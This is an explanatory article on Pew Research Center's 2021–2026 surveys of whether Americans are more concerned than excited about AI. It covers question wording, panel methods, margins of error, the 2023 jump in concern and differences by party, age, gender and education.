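# Pew Research Center's surveys on whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, 2021–2026

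## What Pew asks and what an answer means

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American organization that polls the public on politics, religion, science and technology. Since November 2021 it has asked US adults six times whether the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) in everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In the latest survey, conducted June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% of adults answered "more concerned", 37% "equally" and 9% "more excited" (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

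Those three percentages are the concerned share, the evenly mixed share and the excited share. Net concern is the concerned share minus the excited share, and it was 43 percentage points in June 2026.

### The wording and the three answers

The concern question reads, "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life ..." and offers three answers: "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Pew rotates the order of the first two and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. Some people lean toward whichever answer they read first, and rotation spreads that effect over both sides. Pew Research Center (2026) published this wording along with the programming notes for the online questionnaire. In 2021 Pew used a longer version with a short definition of AI.

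Pew's question has no "neither" or "not sure" option. Someone with no particular feelings about AI can skip the question online or tell a telephone interviewer that they don't know, but almost nobody does. In June 2026, 1% gave no answer. The same survey offered "not sure" when it asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, and 14% chose it. A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) also offered "not sure" when it asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society, and 11% chose it for risks and 15% for benefits. The people who answer "equally" therefore probably include some who are undecided or indifferent, since it is the closest option to a neutral answer, but Pew's published figures don't show how many.

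This matters for how one reads the 37%. In 2021, when the evenly mixed share was 45%, Pew Research Center (2022) took it as a sign of ambivalence. That description fits people who feel both strong concern and strong excitement better than people who feel little of either. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% of adults in the 2025 survey rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high, while 38% called themselves equally concerned and excited. Even if all of the 15% had answered "equally", more than half of the evenly mixed group would be people who did not rate both as high. This is weak evidence, because rating a risk is different from feeling concerned, but it counts against describing the middle group as torn between concern and excitement.

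The middle answer also holds down the excited share. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that all used random samples. Where pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and only 9% reported a positive view in both Pew's survey and one by Gallup. By contrast, in a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 55% expected more harm. The questions differ in more than their answer options, so this gap does not show that a quarter of Americans are excited but choose the middle answer. The format partly explains why only 9% are excited, but not why opinion leans negative, since negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

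### A balance of two feelings

Pew counts everyone who answers "more concerned than excited" the same way, however strong their concern. One respondent might give that answer because she finds customer-service chatbots irritating, wonders vaguely what her bank does with AI, and sees nothing in the technology to look forward to. Another might give it because he lies awake expecting AI to take his job and thinks it might one day kill everybody.

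Pew's question measures only how a respondent's concern compares with her excitement. On a scale from 0 to 10, one respondent might rate her concern at 2 and her excitement at 0, while another might rate his at 10 and 1, and both would count as more concerned than excited. A third who rated both at 8 would count as equally concerned and excited, although she worries far more than the first. A person can also move into the more concerned group without becoming more worried, just by losing interest in what AI might do for her.

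Pew's answers don't show how much of the 52% is mild unease, and other surveys give a mixed picture. Roser cites an October 2026 Ipsos poll in which 17% of adults called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% "extremely good". That suggests most of the concerned are not terrified. But in a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 38% said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The number of strongly worried people seems to depend a good deal on which worry the pollster asks about.

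In its 2021 survey, Pew also asked how people felt about six specific things AI might do, on a five-step scale from "very excited" to "very concerned" (Pew Research Center, 2022). Their answers varied with the application. While 52% were very concerned about AI that could know people's thoughts and behaviors, only 7% were very concerned about AI that could do household chores, and 57% were very or somewhat excited about it. People were split almost evenly on AI that could diagnose medical problems, with 40% very or somewhat excited and 35% very or somewhat concerned. To answer the general question, a respondent has to combine such feelings into one, and two people can do that with different applications in mind. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) makes this a general criticism of questions about "AI", since a person may welcome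 software that helps surgeons but refuse to get into a driverless car.

People can be more concerned than excited about AI without predicting that it will harm society. In a separate survey, used for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Tech Newsday reported in *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) that 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. The 40% is well below the share who feel more concerned than excited, so a fair number of that group must not expect a negative effect.

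The 52% figure also doesn't measure support for any particular policy. A person may be worried about AI and have no faith in the government to do anything useful about it. That combination is probably common, because in the same Pew report, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies.

Many people who are more concerned than excited about AI are still willing to use it. In the 2025 survey, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited, and 73% said they would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. These figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% of adults, or nearly half of the concerned group, must have given both answers.

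### Who answers

Every US result comes from the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. People cannot sign themselves up. According to *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2026), Pew recruits new members about once a year. Since 2018 it has done so by writing to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Within each household it picks the adult whose birthday comes next, so that the choice doesn't depend on who opens the mail. Before 2018, it recruited members through random telephone calls.

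Pew invites some or all of the panel to each survey. In June 2026 it invited 4,069 members and 3,488 responded, 3,362 online and 126 by telephone with a live interviewer. Until June 2024 the panel's surveys ran entirely online. Respondents could use English or Spanish and received between $5 and $20, with larger sums going to people from hard-to-reach groups.

People who agree to take surveys differ from the population as a whole, so Pew weights their answers to correct for this. Suppose adults without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only half of those who respond. Counting each of their answers as 1.2 and everybody else's as 0.8 restores the right proportions. Pew does this for many characteristics at once, including age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, volunteering, religion, party, frequency of internet use, and whether and how people voted in 2024. It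 also trims the most extreme weights to keep a few unusual respondents from swaying the result.

Most of the population targets come from the Census Bureau. The targets for party, religion and internet use come from a separate Pew survey that people can also answer on paper. That survey has a much higher response rate than the panel. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2026) reports a rate of 30% for the newest edition, though the June 2026 weights used the previous one.

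### An 88% response rate and a 3% response rate

Kennedy and colleagues report two response rates for the June 2025 survey. Of the 5,737 panel members Pew invited, 5,023 (88%) responded, but the cumulative response rate was 3%.

The second figure, the cumulative rate, counts from the first attempt to recruit people. Of every 1,000 people Pew tried to recruit, about 110 (11%) answered the recruitment survey, and 80 of those (73%) agreed to join the panel. Only 27 of the joiners (34%) were still active members when the June 2025 survey began, and 24 of them (88%) answered it. That is 2.4% of the original 1,000; Pew's 3% presumably comes from multiplying the unrounded rates. The June 2026 survey also had a cumulative rate of 3%.

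Nearly all the losses behind the low response rate came before Pew invited anyone to this survey, when people ignored a letter, declined to join the panel or later left it. The rate therefore doesn't mean that 97% of Americans refused to talk about AI, and strong feelings about AI are unlikely to have decided who stayed. A low rate makes a result wrong only if people who take part feel differently about AI from people who don't, in ways that the weighting fails to correct.

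With a cumulative response rate of 3%, the results depend heavily on weighting. Pew has to assume that a 40-year-old Republican with a college degree who joins survey panels feels roughly the same about AI as a similar person who throws the invitation away. But people who dislike screens or distrust institutions may both avoid an online panel and dislike AI, in which case the true concerned share would be higher than 52%. Weighting by internet use should correct some of that bias, though probably not all. NORC, a research organization that runs a similar panel called AmeriSpeak, warns that losing members over time can bias results substantially. It also objects to pollsters who publish only the more flattering completion rate, but Pew publishes the cumulative response rate as well.

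Many polls about AI use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, instead of recruiting people at random as Pew Research Center does. In a 2023 comparison of six online samples, Pew found that the average error of the opt-in samples was about twice that of the randomly recruited ones.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly recruited sample differs a little from the population, because chance decides who ends up in it. The margin of error measures how large this difference is likely to be. For the full June 2026 sample, it is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. If Pew repeated the survey many times in the same way, and chance were the only source of error, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.8 points of the true figure. For the 52% who said they were more concerned than excited, that gives a range of 50.2% to 53.8%.

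For a simple random sample, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the percentage written as a fraction and *n* is the number of respondents. With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 3,488, this gives 1.7 points. Pew's margin is slightly wider because weighting makes some answers count for more than others, which reduces precision. The margin is smaller for percentages far from 50%, so for the excited share of 9% it is nearer 1 point. It is much larger for small groups. In 2025 it was 1.6 points for all adults and 4.2 points for the 761 respondents under 30.

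The formula accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It leaves out error from question wording, missing answer options and people who never joined the panel, which could easily be larger than 1.8 points.

### What people say worries them

Pew has twice asked people to explain their worries in their own words. In November 2021 it asked everyone who had just answered "more concerned than excited", 37% of adults at the time, for their main reason. Staff sorted the replies into categories, and the most common was loss of jobs, at 19%. One woman in her 70s, quoted in *AI and Human Enhancement*, expected AI programs to eliminate jobs and asked, "Then what will those people do to survive in life?" Surveillance, hacking and digital privacy followed at 16%, and a lack of human connection and human qualities at 12%. Another 8% feared that AI would become too powerful and outsmart people, 8% that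 people would misuse it, and 7% that people would rely on it too much.

These are percentages of concerned respondents, so the 19% who named jobs were about 7% of all adults. Respondents wrote only what came to mind first, so someone who wrote about privacy may have been worried about jobs too.

In June 2025 Pew asked a different open question. It asked the 1,515 people in half the sample who had rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high to give the main reason for their rating. The most common kind of answer, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Most of those replies were about people becoming dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. One schoolteacher feared that children would not develop curiosity and problem-solving skills. The next most common reasons were harm to the accuracy of information (18%), doubts about human control over AI (17%) and use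 for bad purposes such as scams (11%). Job loss accounted for 9%.

The 2021 respondents were explaining a feeling about AI in daily life, while the 2025 respondents were explaining a judgment about society as a whole, so comparing the two lists can't show that Americans' worries shifted from their jobs to their minds. The two groups were also made up of different kinds of people. In 2025, 57% of adults rated the risks as high but only 50% were more concerned than excited, so some of those who explained their risk rating must have been equally concerned and excited, or more excited than concerned.

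Pew also changed its categories. In 2021 it counted over-reliance on AI separately from the loss of human connection, and in 2025 it put both under one heading. Combined, the two 2021 categories reach up to 19%, level with job loss. So at least part of the apparent shift comes from the change in categories.

Of those asked, 20% in 2021 and 16% in 2025 also wrote nothing. That isn't unusual for the panel, where the share who leave an open-ended question blank ranges from 3% to just over 50%, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. But people who leave the question blank may have different worries from those who answer it.

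Pew has a better measure of opinion on jobs, because it has asked all respondents the same closed question twice. McClain and Park report that the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

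## How the answers changed from 2021 to 2026

More Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in 2026 than in 2024, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. Nearly all of that share's rise since 2021 came in under eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew Research Center listed the answers from all six surveys when it published the June 2026 results. The sample sizes and margins of error below come from its reports on each survey.

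| Survey dates | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Net concern (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov. 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | ±1.6 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 19 |
| Dec. 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | ±1.4 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 23 |
| July 31–Aug. 6, 2023 | 11,201 | ±1.4 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42 |
| Aug. 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | ±1.6 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40 |
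| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | ±1.6 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 40 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | ±1.8 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 43 |

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose 15 points from 2021 to 2026, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. Net concern rose 24 points, 19 of them in the same interval.

### Who changed their answers

The concerned share rose 14 points, while the evenly mixed share fell 10 and the excited share fell 5. (The share who gave no answer rose by the remaining point.) Different changes in individual answers could produce these totals. About 10% of adults may have moved from "equally" to "more concerned" and about 5% from "more excited" to "more concerned". Or 5% may have moved from "more excited" to "equally" while 15% left "equally", nearly all of them for "more concerned", in which case nobody went straight from excitement to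 concern. People may also have moved in the other direction and been outnumbered.

Pew is better placed than most pollsters to tell whether the jump in concern came from a change in who was on its panel, because it surveyed mostly the same people in December 2022 and August 2023. It invited every active panel member to both surveys. In December, 12,448 members received the survey and 11,004 responded (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, *Methodology*, 2023). Of the 12,932 members invited in August, only 571 had joined since December (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2023). Unless many people left the panel and came back, at least 9,100 of the 11,201 August respondents must also have answered in December. A change in the panel is therefore very unlikely to explain the jump. But the published totals don't track individuals, so they can't show who changed their minds.

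### Which changes are larger than chance

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. The two surveys had margins of error of 1.6 and 1.8 points, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points for the change between them, √(1.6² + 1.8²). Chance could therefore have produced the whole difference, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4.

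This margin is only approximate. Pew rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so a published difference of 2 points could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points before rounding. The formula also assumes that the two surveys reached entirely different people. When the same people answer both, the true margin is usually somewhat narrower.

The rise in net concern from 40 to 43 points is also within the margin of error. Net concern has a wider margin than a single share because each person who switches from "more excited" to "more concerned" lowers one share and raises the other. Its formula replaces the *p*(1 − *p*) used for a single share with *c* + *e* − (*c* − *e*)², where *c* and *e* are the concerned and excited shares written as fractions. For June 2026 this is 0.43 instead of 0.25, which widens the margin from 1.8 points to about 2.3. The 2025 margin is 2.1 points, and combining the two gives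 a margin of 3.2 points for the change, slightly more than the 3-point rise.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023. Each survey had a margin of error of 1.4 points, which gives a margin of 2.0 points for the change between them, so the rise was seven times the margin of error.

The excited share also fell, from 18% in 2021 to 15% in 2022. This smaller change looks real because it exceeds the combined margin of error for shares that low, which is about 1.6 points, but Pew changed the question between the two surveys.

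### Changes in wording and method

The 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining that people design them to learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the later version dropped "computer programs" and moved the explanation to the previous question, which asks how much people have heard or read about AI. Respondents in December 2022 therefore still read almost the same definition just before they said how they felt.

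The change in the question may have affected the answers slightly. "Computer programs" sounds more ordinary than "AI", and the new version also made people think about what they had heard before saying how they felt. Either could have reduced excitement, so the 3-point drop in the excited share may reflect the wording, a real change in mood or both. Starting the comparison in December 2022 avoids this problem and leaves out little of the change in concern, since the concerned share was only 1 point higher then than in 2021.

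The other change was the addition of telephone interviews after June 2024. Before then, Pew lent tablets to members without home internet so that they could answer online. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 215 of the 5,410 respondents to the August 2024 survey, about 4%, answered by telephone. People who prefer the telephone may well be warier of technology, and some people answer a live interviewer differently from a screen. But if the share who were more concerned than excited was 20 points higher among telephone respondents than among everyone else, they would raise the overall share by only 0.8 of a point, or somewhat more if Pew's weights count their answers more heavily.

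Pew also switched contractors, from Ipsos to SSRS, by 2024. It began inviting only part of the panel, which halved the number of respondents. The margin of error widened only from 1.4 to 1.6 points, because Pew now picks members so that respondents already resemble the population and their answers need less weighting.

None of these changes happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Ipsos ran both surveys entirely online, both went to the whole active panel, and the wording was identical. Pew Research Center's topline for December 2022 shows that people answered other questions first, and earlier questions can affect later answers. But surveys with quite different contents produced 37% and 38% before the jump and between 50% and 52% in the four readings after it. Question order in one survey could not easily produce that pattern.

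### ChatGPT and rising awareness

The most obvious possible cause is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The December 2022 survey began less than two weeks later, as Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023) noted, and well before OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. So the 38% figure dates from after ChatGPT's release, but before most people had had much time to try it or hear about it. By the next survey, ChatGPT had been in the news for eight months.

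Direct experience of ChatGPT can't account for much of the 14-point jump. Pew found that only 18% of adults had ever used it in 2023, so more than three-quarters of those users would have had to switch to "more concerned" within months to produce the whole rise. People also didn't notice much more AI around them. The share of adults who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day was 28% in December 2022 and 27% in August 2024.

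Most of the people who changed their answer must therefore have been reacting to something they had heard or read. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* noted that concern rose alongside this awareness. It also reported the concerned share separately for those who had heard a lot and those who had heard a little, which makes it possible to test whether greater awareness alone could explain the rise in concern.

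If only awareness of AI had changed after December 2022, and each awareness group had stayed as concerned as it was then, about 37% of Americans would have been more concerned than excited in August 2023. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. The total was 38%, so the figure among people who had heard nothing must have been around 46%. The 37% estimate applies these three rates to the August 2023 population, in which 33% had heard a lot, 56% a little and 10% nothing.

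Greater awareness alone would have slightly lowered the concerned share, because in 2022 the people who had heard the most about AI were the least concerned. The 46% is approximate because it comes from rounded figures, but no plausible value would bring the result close to 52%.

Instead, concern rose steeply within the groups. Among people who had heard a lot, the concerned share rose from 31% to 47% and the excited share fell from 23% to 15%, so net concern rose from 8 points to 32. Among people who had heard a little, the concerned share rose 19 points to 58%. The margins of error for the two groups in August 2023 were 2.4 and 1.9 points, so chance can't explain either rise.

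This test is limited because the groups didn't contain the same people both times. Someone who had heard a little about AI in December and a lot by August moved into the other group, and her views then counted toward that group's results. The categories are also coarse, so a person could hear much more about AI without moving from "a little" to "a lot." The calculation only rules out a simple explanation based on awareness, in which more people became familiar with AI and came to feel the way familiar people already felt. What people were hearing may also have changed. In 2022, someone who had heard a lot about AI might have had voice assistants and shopping recommendations in mind. By August 2023, the same answer probably meant chatbots that could write a student's essay, and many warnings about them.

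That explanation seems more likely, and the later surveys support it. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose further, to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. That increase was twice the one that accompanied the jump in concern, yet the concerned share slipped from 52% to 50%. The share who had used ChatGPT also grew, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2025. If hearing more about AI or trying a chatbot reliably made people more concerned, the concerned share should have kept rising.

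The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, because much else happened in those eight months. Prominent researchers signed public statements warning that AI could lead to human extinction, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI. Some of this probably wouldn't have happened, or would have drawn less attention, without ChatGPT, so it is hard even to define a separate cause. Monthly surveys might have shown whether concern started climbing in January, after GPT-4 appeared in March, or after the warnings that spring. Pew asked the question only at the start and end of the period, so concern could have risen at any point in between, and could even have passed 52% and then fallen back to it.

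### Whether opinion stopped moving after 2023

The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. The combined margin of error is 2.3 points, so any net change was probably small. The total doesn't show that some age groups moved in opposite directions, as did the two parties. It also doesn't show whether people who were already more concerned than excited became more worried.

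Several of Pew's other questions about AI did move over part of this period.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (Aug. 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own life | 55% (Aug. 2024) | 61% (June 2025) | +6 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% (Feb. 2026) | +5 |
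| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (Feb. 2026) | 0 |
| AI will never reach a point where they would trust it with important decisions | 63% (Aug. 2024) | 54% (June 2025) | −9 |

All the changes except the zero are larger than chance would explain, but they don't show that people generally became more negative about AI. The share wanting more control rose as "not sure" fell 5 points and the share comfortable with the control they had fell only 2, so the rise seems to have come more from undecided people forming a view than from comfortable people changing their minds. The regulation figure combines a 20-point rise in distrust among Democrats with a 9-point fall among Republicans, which probably has more to do with the change of president in January 2025 than with AI. People became less negative about trusting AI with important decisions.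 The share who thought they would someday trust it stayed at 13%, while "not sure" rose from 23% to 33%.

Answers to the jobs question are the best evidence that opinion kept getting more negative. They are consistent with a flat share of people saying they were more concerned than excited, since many of those who came to expect job losses may have been concerned already, perhaps about privacy.

Gallup, in a survey with Bentley University, found that negative perceptions of AI had increased in every age group. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of Americans saw AI as doing more harm than good in their daily lives. People who already felt more concerned than excited in 2023 may have taken longer to decide whether AI does harm. Pew could also have missed a modest rise in concern after 2025, since its figures allow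 for a rise of up to 4.4 points.

Pew and the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, each have only one reading on the speed of AI development, so neither can show a trend. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September AP-NORC survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. The 63% and 64% figures are close partly by coincidence, because Pew offered a "not sure" answer, which 16% chose.

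Both figures are well above the share of adults who were more concerned than excited. If opinion on the pace of AI held steady between February and June 2026, at least a tenth of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly but were not more concerned than excited about it.

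## Who is concerned, by party, age, gender, education and use of AI

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, despite large shifts within some groups. Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more concerned, until the two parties were equally concerned. Adults under 30, once the least concerned age group, are now among the most concerned.

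### Republicans and Democrats

The table shows the share of each party that was more concerned than excited about AI in the first survey, the year Republican concern was highest, and the latest survey for which Pew has reported results by party.

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov. 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| July–Aug. 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
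| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |

Anderson and Bishop (2025) note in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. In 2025 the parties were equally concerned, and their other answers were nearly the same. In each party, 39% felt equally concerned and excited, while 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were more excited than concerned, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025). Pew's release of the June 2026 results doesn't break them down by party, so the parties may have diverged again since.

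Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the first four surveys, and Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in all of them. Donald Trump, a Republican, took office in January 2025. Five months later, concern was 9 points lower among Republicans than in 2023 and 5 points higher among Democrats. Each party makes up roughly half the sample, so the margin of error for either change is about 3 points, and both changes are probably real. They may have occurred because people worry more about AI when the other party holds the White House.

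But this explanation can't account for the larger rise before 2023. Democrats' concern rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, and three-quarters of their total rise since 2021 came during that presidency. Republicans' concern rose 14 points between 2021 and 2023, so whatever pushed concern up in those years affected both parties about equally.

If the change of president caused the whole shift between the parties, being out of power adds about 7 points to a party's concern, half as much as concern had already risen in both parties. This rough estimate assumes that being out of power adds *w* points to either party's concern, and that Republicans are otherwise *d* points more concerned than Democrats. Then *d* + *w* = 13 in 2023 and *d* − *w* = −1 in 2025, so *w* = 7 and *d* = 6. The calculation isn't evidence that the change of president caused the shift, since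 some values of *w* and *d* would fit any two gaps.

Views on regulation change more with the president's party. Pew Research Center found that between August 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. In a March 2025 survey that Anderson and Bishop also describe, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the United States. This suggests that Democrats distrusted the people then in charge more than they distrusted regulation.

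Views of AI companies have also split by party, although that question doesn't mention the government. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did. Part of the reason may be Trump's position on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he has opposed slowing its development for fear of losing ground to China. If people are reacting to that policy, his supporters would become less worried and his opponents more worried, but a Republican president with a different policy might not have the same effect.

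### Wider party gaps on other questions in 2026

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider party gap than Pew found in 2025. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Unlike Pew, YouGov counts independents separately, but that alone is unlikely to explain why YouGov found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans when Pew found a tie.

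The parties may have diverged after June 2025, or Democrats may worry more intensely than Republicans. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), nearly equal shares of Republicans (84%) and Democrats (85%) saw at least some risk to society from AI. YouGov's figures, by contrast, count only people who considered the risks very serious. Pew's question doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so it would miss a difference in intensity.

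The closest substitute for a June 2026 party split is a University of Pennsylvania survey conducted from June 16 to July 19. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next 10 years. Chance could explain that gap, since the margin of error for the difference is about 7 points. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to believe the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% versus 58%). So Democrats and Republicans probably still gave fairly similar answers to general questions in mid-2026, even as they disagreed about severity and what the government should do.

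The change to a Republican president probably affected the party gap, but something else must have been pushing Republicans toward concern at the same time. If the change of president were the only cause, conservatives' concern should have fallen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share of conservatives concerned about AI causing the end of humanity went from 45% to 44%, while the share of liberals rose from 42% to 61%. Gallup also found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group in 2026 but had the largest fall in trust over the previous year, from 41% to 35%.

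### Age

McClain and Park give the concerned share for four age groups in all six surveys.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Every age group became much more concerned between 2022 and 2023. After that, concern rose another 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. In 2023 the oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest. By 2026 the difference was 4 points, within the margin of error.

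These opposite changes almost exactly cancel out in the national total. Each group's effect on the total is its change multiplied by its share of the adult population. The shares below are approximate.

| Age group | Share of adults | Change, 2023–2026 (points) | Effect on the total (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 20% | +13 | +2.6 |
| 30–49 | 33% | +3 | +1.0 |
| 50–64 | 24% | −12 | −2.9 |
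| 65 and over | 23% | −2 | −0.5 |
| All adults | 100% | | +0.2 |

In June 2026 the margins of error were probably about 4.7 points for people under 30 and 3.5 for those aged 50 to 64, up from 4.2 and 3.1 in the larger 2025 sample. With these margins, a change between 2023 and 2026 would have to exceed about 6 points for people under 30 and 4.5 for those aged 50 to 64 to be clearly more than chance. Both changes are at least twice that. Year-to-year changes are less certain. The 8-point rise among people under 30 from 2025 to 2026 is only slightly beyond its margin of error, and the 3-point rise among people 65 and over is within it.

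McClain and Park's headline is about young adults, but the share who are more concerned than excited fell almost as much among people aged 50 to 64, and that fall is harder to explain. Their excited share barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so nearly everyone who left the concerned group must have ended up among the equally concerned and excited. They may have found something to like about AI, or stopped having strong feelings about it. They did not become more relaxed about jobs, as the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs went from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026.

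Party alone does not explain why the age groups moved apart between 2023 and 2025. Younger adults lean Democratic and older ones lean Republican, and concern rose 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 among Republicans. But if party were all that mattered, the 7-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 would require about 86% of them to be Republicans, and the 5-point rise among people under 30 would require all of them to be Democrats. The actual shares are much lower, so age must matter separately.

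Worries about jobs probably explain part of the rise in concern among young adults. The share of under-30s expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase of any age group. But they don't seem to be worried mainly about the jobs they already have. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, 29% of people under 30 were worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Some may be more worried about jobs they don't have yet, which the question didn't cover.

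Young people are also more pessimistic about what AI will do to people and the environment. In a June 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 58% and 40%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a larger gap in mid-2026, when 67% of under-30s and 35% of people 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on environmental protection and sustainability. Neither survey shows which of these worries made young adults more concerned overall.

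### Gender, education and race

Kennedy and colleagues break down the June 2025 answers further. The table also includes how often people think they interact with AI.

| Group | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 55% | 36% | 8% |
| Men | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| High school or less | 54% | 36% | 9% |
| Some college | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| College graduate | 46% | 39% | 14% |
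| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| White | 52% | 39% | 8% |
| Black | 51% | 39% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 47% | 37% | 14% |
| Interact with AI several times a day or more | 42% | 41% | 16% |
| Once a day or several times a week | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Less often | 62% | 34% | 4% |

The 10-point gap between women and men is well outside its margin of error of about 3 points. It was almost the same in August 2024, when 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited. Women interact with AI somewhat less than men, but that explains very little of the gap. If women and men at each level of use were as concerned as the national average for that level, the gap would be less than 2 points.

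Women may expect to benefit less from AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, 31% of men and 18% of women thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Men and women mostly gave similar answers about specific worries, though 63% of women were highly worried about losing human connection, compared with 52% of men. Lower expectations alone could make women more likely than men to be "more concerned than excited", even if they worry no more than men do.

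People with postgraduate degrees were 11 percentage points less likely than those with no more than a high school education to be more concerned than excited about AI. Yet they were more likely to rate both its risks for society as high (61% against 51%) and its benefits as high (33% against 20%). People with less education were more often unsure about the risks and benefits.

The education gap has hardly changed since 2021, when 32% of people with a bachelor's degree or more and 40% of those without one were more concerned than excited. By 2025 the share had risen by about 13 points in both groups. The racial differences are smaller. Hispanic adults were 5 points less likely than White adults to be more concerned and 6 points more likely to be more excited. Pew's report doesn't include margins of error for these groups, so the 5-point difference should be treated with some caution.

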